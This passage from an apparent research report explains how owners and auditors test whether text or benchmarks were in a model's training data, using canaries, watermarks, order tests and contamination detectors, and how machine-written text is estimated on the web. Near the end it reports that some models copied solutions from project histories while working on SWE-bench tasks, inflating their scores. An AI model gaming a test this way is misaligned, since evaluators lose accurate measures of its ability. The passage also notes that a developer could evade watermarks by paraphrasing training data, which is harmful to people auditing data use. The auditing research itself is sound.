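Researchers disagree about whether traps allow a sound test. Wei and colleagues say traps lack the randomness a hypothesis test needs, while Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, say the randomness of the invented passages is enough. Meeus and colleagues reported AUCs, which do not give an error rate for a single book. But they sampled their passages at random, so an owner could generate 999 more with the same settings and apply the rank test.

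### Text written with a secret key

A watermark spreads the random mark over the wording itself. In the most common scheme, a language model writes or rephrases the text. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. The lists change from position to position, so readers see no pattern, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text without the watermark should contain about 100 green tokens, and the chance of 130 or more is below one in 50,000.

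Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for green tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 1 7B on 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and varied the share that another model had written with a watermark. To test the result, they fed watermarked text through the fine-tuned model and checked how often its top guess for the next token was green. Without access to the model's probabilities, they prompted it about 10,000 times and counted green tokens in the replies. The table shows the smallest share of marked training text at which the p-value fell below about 10⁻⁵:

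| Access to the suspect model | Auditor has the marked training text | Auditor has only other text with the same watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 1% | 5% |
| Replies only | 1% | 10% |

The smallest nonzero share that Sander and colleagues tested was one percent. The p-values are reliable only if the auditor corrects for repeated tokens. A prompt with watermarked text contains many green tokens, so a model that repeats parts of its prompt will seem to prefer them. Without a correction, the reply-only test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on watermarked text. Sander and colleagues removed these false alarms by counting each combination of tokens once and skipping those that the prompt already contained.

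These shares apply to fine-tuning. No single owner could supply 5% of a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, but an owner who tests with the exact marked text needs a far smaller share.

### Marked benchmarks

Benchmark makers have the exact text, and they can rephrase their questions before release. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote the questions of three benchmarks with a different key for each. The researchers then trained models with a billion weights on 10 billion tokens and inserted the benchmarks into 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training steps. The gains are in percentage points of accuracy:

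| Contaminated steps | ARC-Easy: p-value | ARC-Easy: gain | ARC-Challenge: p-value | ARC-Challenge: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 4.3 | 0.06 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² | 18.2 | below 10⁻¹² | 24.9 |

The test gave stronger evidence of a leak when the leak had inflated the score more. The evidence was weaker for ARC-Challenge, which has only 64,000 tokens, than for ARC-Easy, which has 112,000. After 16 contaminated steps, only 53% of the model's predicted tokens on ARC-Easy were green, compared with the 50% expected by chance, but 47,000 predictions were enough to rule out chance. Larger Llama 3 models scored about the same on the original and rephrased ARC-Easy questions, but rephrasing made some questions incoherent, especially in mathematics.

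Rastogi and colleagues use the watermark differently. They generate several rephrasings of each document with different keys, publish one and keep the others private. Later, for each document, they compute:

- difference = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

A model that trained on the published versions should assign them lower perplexity on average than the unpublished ones, and a paired t-test checks whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. All versions come from the same process, which avoids a flaw in earlier tests that compared human originals with machine rephrasings. A simple word-based classifier distinguished originals from rephrasings with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five benchmarks, but it could not distinguish two rephrasings made with different keys.

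To test the method, a Pythia model was trained further on 6.7 billion tokens that included four watermarked benchmarks once each. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. The p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶, while ordinary membership scores had AUCs of about 0.5. Rephrasing without a watermark gave p-values from 0.02 to 0.001, so the watermark made the test more sensitive, probably because it makes the wording less predictable and models memorize such wording better. The method gave no significant result for six held-out sets with the same keys, although one p-value was 0.07.

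The rank test also works here. Suppose an owner has two versions of each of ten articles and flips a coin for each article to decide which version to publish. The flips have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible outcomes. If a model was not trained on the articles, the chance that it ranks the published version higher for all ten is at most 1 in 1,024, as long as the published versions have not influenced other pages.

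Machine rephrasing suits test questions and abstracts better than novels. *LexiMark* (2025) changes the text less, replacing selected words with rarer synonyms, and reports higher AUCs than earlier marks. But a fixed rule for choosing synonyms isn't random, so an owner who wants an exact error rate would have to choose at random among suitable synonyms.

### The order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their training data, which gives them a random order they can use in a later test even if they never planned one. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to show that another model derives from the developer's. This works because models retain recent training examples better than early ones, and traces of the order survive further training.

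The developer scores a sample of its own training examples with the suspect model and computes the rank correlation between each example's log-likelihood and its position in the training order. A positive correlation suggests that the suspect descends from the developer's model. If the suspect is independent, every order was equally likely, so the developer can get an exact p-value by comparing the observed correlation with those for random reorderings. A model that another company trained on the same documents in a different order should show no correlation. The test therefore identifies a particular training run and does not show whether a given document was in the suspect's own training data.

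The correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation from zero with 10,000 examples and ten standard deviations with a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. The test also suggested that one widely used Pythia model, documented as trained on deduplicated data, had trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

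The same idea can link a text to a model, even if the text copies nothing. One version counts the eight-token sequences that the text shares with each batch of training data and checks whether later batches match more often. With text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 for 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 for 19.2 million, so this version needs far more text than a single social media post contains.

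A second version repeats the last part of training with the data in a different order and checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. Fluent text should be about equally probable under all of them, so fluency should have little effect on the comparison. With 640 tokens from OLMo 2 7B and two retrained models, the median p-value was about 0.001. These p-values are approximate, and results varied widely between samples. In tests on very small models, the method failed after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

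### Which objections have replies

Owners have to add any marks before a developer collects the text. This limitation has no general solution, and an author whose book is already online can't go back and insert a canary. Some pages already contain random strings that could serve the same purpose, such as the hashes in BLOOM's training data, but a random identifier that appears on only one page will probably leave too weak a trace.

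Deduplication can remove repeated strings and traps. Meeus and colleagues reply that most developers remove only duplicate documents, and that searching for repeated passages takes a lot of computation. They also hid a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that the crawling software behind Common Crawl, a large public web archive, collected it. But Shilov and colleagues point out that the makers of several large corpora do remove exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. They propose varying each copy slightly and spacing the changes evenly, so that no shared run is long enough for such a filter to catch. In fine-tuning data, the AUC for a 100-token trap was 0.90 with ten exact copies, 0.87 with ten variants that each differed in four tokens, and 0.59 with a single copy. The experiment used fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well varied traps survive in pretraining.

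Canaries, traps and the paired test of Rastogi and colleagues all need token probabilities, which developers of closed commercial models usually withhold. The reply-only watermark test doesn't need them, but Sander and colleagues tried it only on fine-tuned models. A developer could also run the test on its own model and publish the p-value without releasing the weights. The training-order test still worked when Kuditipudi and colleagues made rough estimates of token probabilities from single replies. It also requires the order of the training data, which few developers publish, but Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only a harmless part, such as Wikipedia.

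Later training can weaken a mark. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model again on human text, the average p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained to write watermarked text lose the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. Both findings can be true, because a test over many thousands of tokens can detect a preference too weak to show in an ordinary reply. Wei and colleagues left open whether random strings survive the process that turns a model into an assistant.

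A developer who wants to avoid detection can delete hidden text or paraphrase everything before training. The benchmark watermark is meant mainly for accidental leaks, and it would fail if a developer trained the model to predict only the answers, because only the questions are watermarked. Watermarking the answers too would solve this, but many answers are too short to carry a watermark.

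## Can likelihood show that a benchmark was in the training data?

A benchmark score is meant to predict how well a model will answer questions it has not seen. If the model trained on the benchmark's questions, because its developer added them or a web crawl collected them, the score overstates how well it will do on new ones. Most benchmarks carry no watermark, so an auditor has to test the questions as published.

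Likelihood scores detect some forms of benchmark contamination much better than others. Exact copies of the questions are the easiest to detect, because the auditor can score the same text the model trained on. Paraphrases are harder. LiRA flagged nearly every news article that had near-copies in the training data, but few that had only paraphrases there. An auditor who scores the published wording would therefore probably miss most training on paraphrases, and translations share even less wording with the original.

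Developers also train models on questions with worked answers, often written by a stronger model. The auditor can get the question and the final answer but not the working, which makes up most of the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a question, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable, so there is no fixed training text.

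Many benchmarks also have a training split, which anyone may train on, and a test split, which is reserved for scoring. An auditor who finds that a model was trained on a benchmark still has to show which split was in the training data, even though the two may be very similar.

### Pooled scores and their false alarms

A single question is short, and membership scores for single texts are close to chance on pretrained models. Contamination detectors therefore pool evidence over the whole benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, compared three such detectors on 25 models. Two were versions of dataset inference, one with a real held-out set and one with the generated held-out set that Zhao, Maini and colleagues proposed. The other, CoDeC, places one question from the benchmark in front of another:

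- CoDeC(benchmark) = share of questions whose average log-likelihood is lower after another question from the same benchmark than on their own

An example from a benchmark usually helps a model that has not trained on that benchmark, because it shows the format and vocabulary. A model that has trained on the benchmark gains little from the example and may do worse. A benchmark counts as contaminated if its score is above 0.8 and clean if its score is below 0.6. Scores in between are inconclusive.

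Two of the experiments used models with known training data. For Pythia, Zarzecki and colleagues took 2,000 texts each from the training and held-out parts of four Pile collections and tested four model sizes. For OLMo 2, they tested three sizes on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and DROP (questions about a paragraph). Of these, only the training split of GSM8K was in OLMo 2's training data.

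| Detector | Pythia: correct verdicts out of 32 | OLMo 2: correct verdicts out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference, real held-out set | 28 | 12 |
| Dataset inference, generated held-out set | 12 | 13 (3 tests could not run) |
| CoDeC | 16 | 9 |

Dataset inference with real held-out text did well on Pythia, where the comparison text came from the same source as the suspect text. On all three OLMo 2 models, it correctly flagged the training split of GSM8K, but it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP, which the models had not been trained on. These were 6 false alarms in 15 clean cases, compared with the one or two expected at the chosen significance level of 10%. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits of MMLU and DROP differ in difficulty or style, and that this difference caused the false alarms.

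The 13 correct verdicts for the generated held-out set are weak evidence that the method works, because it flagged only one of the 15 splits it could test on OLMo 2. On Pythia it missed all 16 training sets and wrongly flagged the held-out Hacker News posts for every model size. A benchmark has too little text to train a good generator, so a classifier could tell the generated endings from the real ones with an AUC of up to 0.90. With a generator trained on nearly the full Pile collections, that AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and correct verdicts on Pythia rose from 12 to 23.

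CoDeC flagged all 32 Pythia sets, including the 16 that the models had never seen, so it could not separate the training split from the test split. It gave lower scores to benchmarks that were in neither split, so it can detect whether a model is familiar with a kind of text.

Across all the experiments with known answers, including those on medical and Polish models, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Zarzecki and colleagues ran each detector with default settings, so careful tuning might do somewhat better. The detectors also often missed contamination. Dataset inference failed to detect the training split of a medical exam benchmark in all seven medical models that had been trained on it. Among commercial models, Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag for the GSM8K training split. The researchers infer that Gemma 3 probably was not trained on it, but a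 test that misses this often gives only slight support for that inference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result limited to the method and access used.

### The order of the questions

The order of the questions in a benchmark file may have nothing to do with their content. Yonatan Oren and colleagues built a test on this in 2023. If the makers put the questions in an arbitrary order, a model that never trained on the file has no reason to prefer that order to another. A model that did train on it may have learned which question follows which. The test works as follows:

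1. Join the questions in their published order and compute the log-likelihood of the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions at random and compute it again, m times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles with a log-likelihood at least as high as the published order) / (1 + m).

Suppose an auditor runs 999 shuffles and three of them score higher than the published order. The p-value is then 4/1,000, or 0.4%. The error rate holds for the same reason as with a canary, because if the model had not trained on the file, the published order would score like another random shuffle.

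This test doesn't need comparable unseen text, which dataset inference lacked for MMLU and DROP. Every shuffle contains the same questions, so difficulty, subject and date don't vary between shuffles. Even a tiny benchmark has enough possible orders, since five questions can be arranged in 120 ways.

The p-value is valid only if the order of the questions was arbitrary. If the makers sorted the questions by subject, each question would help the model predict the next, and the published order would have a higher likelihood than most shuffles even if the model had never trained on the file. An auditor who knows the subjects can avoid this problem by shuffling questions only within each subject.

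The test can also miss contamination, because it detects only training that kept neighbouring questions together, as when a crawler collects the whole file. Fine-tuning usually presents questions one at a time in random order, which teaches the model nothing about the published order. The auditor also needs token probabilities. A benchmark may be too long for the model to process at once, in which case the auditor would have to test it in pieces.

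### Accuracy on reworded and new questions

Auditors without token probabilities can rewrite the benchmark's questions, or write new ones of the same kind, and check whether the model's accuracy drops. It should drop more for a model that memorized the answers than for one that can work them out.

But the new version may simply be harder. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short text, clean models did about 21 percentage points better on the original questions than on paraphrases. An auditor who took that gap as evidence would accuse every one of them. The comparison therefore needs a control:

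- excess gap = (target's accuracy on original questions − its accuracy on new ones) − (the same difference for clean models)

If a model scores 80% on the original HellaSwag and 62% on the paraphrases, its gap is 18 points. Clean models have a gap of 21 points, so the excess is −3 points and this comparison gives no sign of contamination.

*CleanScore* reports results for 47 public models and 74 copies of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned under known conditions. Among the fine-tuned models, the estimated effect was +0.187 where the test set had leaked and −0.012 where only the legitimate training split had been used. The estimate thus distinguished the two splits, which dataset inference and CoDeC failed to do.

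An auditor of a commercial model has to find clean models for the control. Other companies' models are candidates, but they may have trained on the same benchmark, which would widen their gap and hide the target's. A small gap does not prove that a model is clean, because training on a question can also help with a paraphrase of it. *CleanScore* notes that a model can be unaffected by rewording and still have gained from many problems of the same shape. It also cites a 2025 comparison of twenty ways of updating a benchmark, in which no change that preserved the questions' meaning significantly reduced the effect of contamination across all the benchmarks. Newly written questions avoid this problem, but it is harder to match their difficulty to that of the original questions.

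### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers commonly train them first by fine-tuning on worked answers and then by reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested whether ten detection methods still work on such models.

They took six benchmarks of mathematics and science questions, randomly chose half of the questions in each as members, and held out the rest. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on the members with worked answers by a stronger model, along with other training data. To score a question, they had the model answer it eight times, computed the detection score for each response and averaged the eight scores.

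The text being scored is therefore the model's own output. An outside auditor would not have the worked answers the model trained on, so could not score them. But as the five-word example showed, the average loss of sampled text reflects the model's entropy. Here the plain loss mostly measures how confident the model is in its answers, and the test works only if the model is more confident on questions it trained on.

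After fine-tuning, the benchmark was in the training data, and some methods could tell members from non-members. The table shows the AUC, averaged over the six benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning on questions from outside the benchmarks. Max-K% is the counterpart of Min-K% and uses the most probable tokens.

| Detection method | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
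| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Plain loss | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Min-K% and Max-K%, averaged | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| The other six methods, averaged | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Half of the ten methods had an AUC of 0.56 or less even before reinforcement learning. LiRA, which needs access to data like the model's training data, remained useful. The AUCs for individual benchmarks are noisy. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so each AUC for it is based on 15 members and 15 non-members and has a standard error of about 0.1.

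Scores stayed inflated after the evidence of contamination had faded. The model fine-tuned on clean data averaged 38.4% accuracy on the six benchmarks, and the model fine-tuned on contaminated data averaged 47.2%. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated model still averaged 45.6%. Using benchmark questions only in the reinforcement learning stage brought no gain (39.7% accuracy, against 40.5% with clean questions), though Wang and colleagues kept that stage short.

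The signal fades because reinforcement learning makes the model more confident in its answers in general. The model was already fairly confident on members, so its loss has more room to fall on non-members. Suppose reinforcement learning lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.15 on members and from 0.35 to 0.18 on non-members. The gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03, although the model has forgotten nothing. To check that forgetting was not the cause, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the contaminated model further on clean data, and the contamination was still detectable.

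They trace the effect to a limit that common reinforcement learning algorithms place on how much any one answer can change the model. In a run without that limit, the plain loss kept nearly all of its AUC. They also give a proof, but it assumes a simplified model and reinforcement learning on the benchmark questions themselves, so the experiments are better evidence.

Wang and colleagues also took advanced reasoning models and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with worked answers as the last step of training. Accuracy rose sharply, but almost all the detection methods performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident on the half of each benchmark they had not been trained on, apparently because they had learned how to answer that kind of question as well as the particular questions. A real auditor would have a harder task than the researchers, because if a whole benchmark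 leaks, there is no unseen half to compare with.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known recent finding of contamination did not use likelihood. It concerned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its change to the code satisfies hidden tests. Model developers routinely reported their scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for no longer doing so.

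One reason, unrelated to training data, is that some of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark.

The other reason is contamination, and OpenAI found the first signs of it in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

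To look for more cases, OpenAI gave models part of an item and asked for the rest. In this kind of test, the missing part can be a wrong option from a multiple-choice question. Wrong options are often arbitrary, so a model that reproduces an unusual one was probably trained on it. OpenAI automated the procedure with GPT-5, which received each task with its official solution and had 15 turns to draw out details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Another model rated how much task-specific information the answers contained, and the strongest cases were also checked for whether GPT-5 had given too much away.

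All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, gave the old and new versions of a text pattern used to validate usernames.

This is regurgitation, so the requirements for other copied passages apply to it. GPT-5.2's short fix is weaker evidence than the comment Claude quoted, because much of the fix follows from a hint that the software "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The comment is harder to guess. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks showed strong contamination, or the procedure's false positive rate, which is how often it would find strong contamination in tasks that no model could have seen.

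The outputs also do not show that the benchmark file itself was in the training data. The fixes are in the projects' public code, and a task's identifier consists of the project's name and the number of the original code change, so a model could have learned both from the projects. A model that remembers a fix has the same advantage on the benchmark wherever it read the fix, but an order test on the benchmark file could miss this contamination completely.

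In an earlier review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain rated the contamination risk of SWE-bench Verified as high and described the projects it draws on as familiar. Epoch AI's own results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed", one of the ratings in a benchmark auditing scheme that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the solution. These precautions stop a model from looking up the answer during the test, but they cannot remove what it learned in training.

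OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The same probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and, as The Decoder reported, withdrew the recommendation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories while working on the tasks. This copying inflates a model's score even if the model never trained on the solutions, so a test for training data would not detect it.

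## Can likelihood show that a training corpus contains machine-written text?

The earlier audits looked for human work in a model's training data, such as a novel or a set of test questions. A corpus can also contain text that a language model wrote. People who assemble a corpus want to know how much of it is machine-written, so they need machine-text detectors, which judge whether a person or a model wrote each document. A company that sells access to a model may suspect that a competitor trained on the model's replies. It has only the competitor's finished model to examine, so it needs membership inference on machine-written text.

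### Text from recent models

Binoculars, which scores a text using its loss under two Falcon models, separated human from machine writing almost perfectly when Koike and colleagues tested it on generators from 2023 and earlier. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used it to find websites that consist mostly of machine-written prose. Because the score for a single page is unreliable, *DeGenTWeb* scored 15 pages per site and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores. The method wrongly labelled about 0.12% of human-written sites from 2014 as machine-written, and it missed about 1.5% of sites whose main text was generated by language models from short descriptions.

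In September 2026 the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder. He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the new version, and their method recognized none of them. Binoculars classifies text that scores below about 0.9 as machine-written, and the median page score rose from 0.86 on the old Wix sites to 0.97 on the new ones. They then built seven sites with each of nine models from 2026. The method missed all the sites by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three GPT models (5.5, 6 Sol and 6.1 Sol), and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It detected most sites by MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

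This is probably partly because the best detection score uses the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which are not available for closed models. Binoculars uses Falcon's probabilities instead, which works only as long as other models write text that Falcon can predict well.

Trained classifiers instead learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. When He and Govindan replaced Binoculars with Pangram's commercial classifier, they identified all 67 new Wix sites. Pangram also classified 1,320 individual pages without error, while any single Binoculars cut-off would have misjudged at least 37.5% of them. But running Pangram on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. They therefore kept Binoculars for their survey and call its results a lower bound.

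### False alarms on ordinary pages

The best evidence on false alarms comes from old web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two detectors on pages that Common Crawl had archived between 2019 and 2021. Capable language models had produced very little of the web by then, so nearly every flag is a mistake. One detector was Binoculars, and the other was Open Pangram, a free classifier from the same company. Visokay and colleagues had set both cut-offs to give 1% false positives on benchmark text. On real pages the rates were higher:

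| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

As a check, they ran Pangram's commercial version on a random sample of 20,100 of these pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

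Open Pangram's mistakes clustered within websites, which suggests that it reacts to repeated page templates. He and Govindan found something similar in the 20 human sites that their method wrongly labelled. Some still contained standard footers. Another hosted the Bible, which Binoculars flagged for the same reason that it flags the United States Constitution.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes detectors as biased against non-native writers of English and unreliable on edited or paraphrased text, and therefore avoids judging single documents. In languages other than English, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 36% of machine-written benchmark texts and Binoculars caught 15%.

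The two detectors differ on edited text partly because they detect different things. On essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a language model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. Which result is better depends on whether a corpus builder wants to count human drafts that a chatbot polished. He and Govindan did not, and their method labelled fewer than 1% of polished sites as machine-written. They did not study deliberate evasion, but note that many ways of evading detectors work.

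### From flagged documents to a true share

A detector with known error rates can still give a good estimate for a whole corpus. If s is the true share of machine-written documents, the detector flags some of those and some of the human ones:

- flagged share = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR
- s = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The second line, which rearranges the first, is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose a detector flags 12% of a corpus, catches 90% of machine-written documents and wrongly flags 3% of human ones. The true share is then (12 − 3) / (90 − 3), or about 10%. If the detector wrongly flags 8% of human documents instead, the true share is about 5%. At a false positive rate of 12%, the flags are no evidence of machine writing.

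Correcting for missed documents raises the estimate. With a false positive rate of 3% and a detection rate of only 50%, the true share would be about 19%. When the two rates are close together, a small error in either one makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose a detector catches 10% of machine text, flags 3% of human text, and flags 5% of a corpus. The implied share is 29%, but it drops to 17% if the false positive rate is really 4%.

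Binoculars may be close to that position on the current web. It detected 34% to 73% of the machine text in benchmarks, depending on the collection. In recent crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

The error rates also have to come from text like that in the corpus. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of the pages from before 2022 that were in English and another language. An auditor who corrected that figure with the 4.5% false-positive rate for English-only pages and a 72% detection rate from a benchmark would conclude that about 36% of the pages were machine-written, when the true share was close to zero.

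This kind of correction doesn't show whether any particular document is machine-written, so it doesn't help much with filtering. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained machine text in August 2026. If Open Pangram catches 72% of those pages, filtering 1,000 pages would remove 236 machine-written ones and 30 human ones, and about one in eight of the remaining pages would still be machine-written. Among 1,000 pages in two languages, where the estimated share is 20.2%, the filter would remove 145 machine-written pages and 227 human ones.

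Accusations against individual writers are even harder to judge. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as machine-written. The author denies using AI, and a detector's score cannot establish whether that is true.

### How much of the web

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of the correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls. They estimated the machine-written share and the detectors' error rates together, allowing the rates to differ by language, text length, type of web address and how well other sites link to the page's site. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on random samples of English pages for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* and reported the flags without correcting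 for detector errors.

| Study | What it counts | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text, if AI wrote or edited them | Open Pangram, and Binoculars for English, corrected for errors | 23.6% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with clear signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% in July 2026 |
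| He and Govindan | English sites with 15 pages of prose, if most of it is machine-written | Binoculars on 15 pages per site | 20.9% of sites archived from January to July 2026 |

The first two studies used the same detector, but their figures for English pages differ by a factor of about three (32.8% for Visokay and colleagues, 10% for Pew). Correcting for detector errors would raise the Pew figure only to about 13%, assuming a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 72%. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with enough text to judge, and they calculate that the detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of all the English pages they drew on.

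The two groups may also have set up the detector differently. It flagged about 1.1% of pre-ChatGPT .com pages in the Pew samples from 2021 and 5.2% of those in the other study, which were from 2019 to 2021. This suggests that Pew used a stricter cut-off or that the groups cleaned the text differently. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release.

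Visokay and colleagues give a narrow margin of error, from 22.9% to 24.4%. But when a detector flags more pages each year, either the web contains more machine text or the detector flags more human pages, for example because people have picked up chatbot phrases, and the flags alone cannot show which. Visokay and colleagues assume that the error rates changed once, after 2021. When they let the false positive rate drift gradually in a pilot run, the estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%. A large rise since 2022 seems beyond doubt, but the present level is much less certain than the margin implies.

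An ageing detector can also distort a trend. In He and Govindan's likelihood-based survey, the share of new sites flagged rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in the first half of 2025, and then dipped. They suspect that site owners had switched to models whose text Binoculars cannot recognize. Over the same period, the corrected estimate by Visokay and colleagues was growing faster than before, by about 8 percentage points a year.

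### How much of the scientific literature

Studies of scientific papers often estimate language model use from word counts, without a detector. They choose words that language models use unusually often, fit the trend in each word's use before ChatGPT, and extend that trend to estimate how often people would use the word today. If a word should appear in 2% of abstracts but appears in 14%, a language model must have been used on at least the extra 12% of abstracts.

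*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that almost 90% of full papers from December 2025 show such signs. For 2024 it estimates 52% of full papers and 31% of abstracts, whereas earlier studies that used the gap in word frequency found 12% to 16%. All these figures include light editing, so they do not mean that machines wrote nine papers in ten. They also depend on the assumption that, without LLMs, people's vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend.

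A fixed list of marker words goes out of date, as a detector does. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026), which covers 207,111 papers, reports that the excess of marker words has been shrinking. Under a method that assumes a constant excess per assisted paper, this decline would look like a change in the number of authors using models.

The share of machine-written papers in a category is also a poor guide to where most of them are. The preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science because it was receiving too many machine-written ones. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, confirm that the share is higher among reviews, but ordinary papers are so much more numerous that they include almost six times as many machine-written ones.

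### When a model trains on another model's output

Developers sometimes train a model to imitate another by training it on the other's replies, a practice called distillation. An unusually low loss on those replies does not by itself show that distillation took place, because language models tend to give each other's prose a low loss anyway. In the experiment by Naseh and Mireshghallah, GPT-Neo usually gave other models' Wikipedia-style text a lower loss than its own training text, even though it was released before any of those models and so cannot have trained on their output.

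If about a quarter of crawlable pages contain machine-written text, any model trained on a recent crawl has learned from some chatbot output, even if its developer never distilled another model. A competitor alleging distillation would have to show more chatbot output than a recent crawl would account for.

A model's output can enter the corpus collected for its next version in the same way, when people publish it and the developer gathers those pages. A likelihood test on that corpus would flag this text whether or not the new version had trained on it. Training on this text would also leave a weaker trace than training on human text, because a model learns least from tokens it already predicts well.

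The second experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which trained a copy of each image generator on the original's output, gives the clearest measurement of this situation. An auditor had to recognize the images used in that training among two other groups: images by the original that the copy had not trained on, and new images by the copy. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, for a likelihood score and for the researchers' own method:

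| Generator | Likelihood score, against the original's other images | Likelihood score, against the copy's new images | Own method, against the original's other images | Own method, against the copy's new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 99.6% | 91.8% | 100% | 99.0% |
| RAR | 95.6% | 20.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.4% | 1.0% | 56.0% | 42.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.8% | 0.0% | 52.8% | 54.0% |

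VAR and RAR generate an image piece by piece, as language models generate a sentence. For both, the likelihood score could tell which of the original model's images the copy had trained on. It was useful for telling those training images from the copy's own new images only for VAR. The copies had made five passes over a small collection, so a text model that saw each of millions of replies once would probably retain much less.

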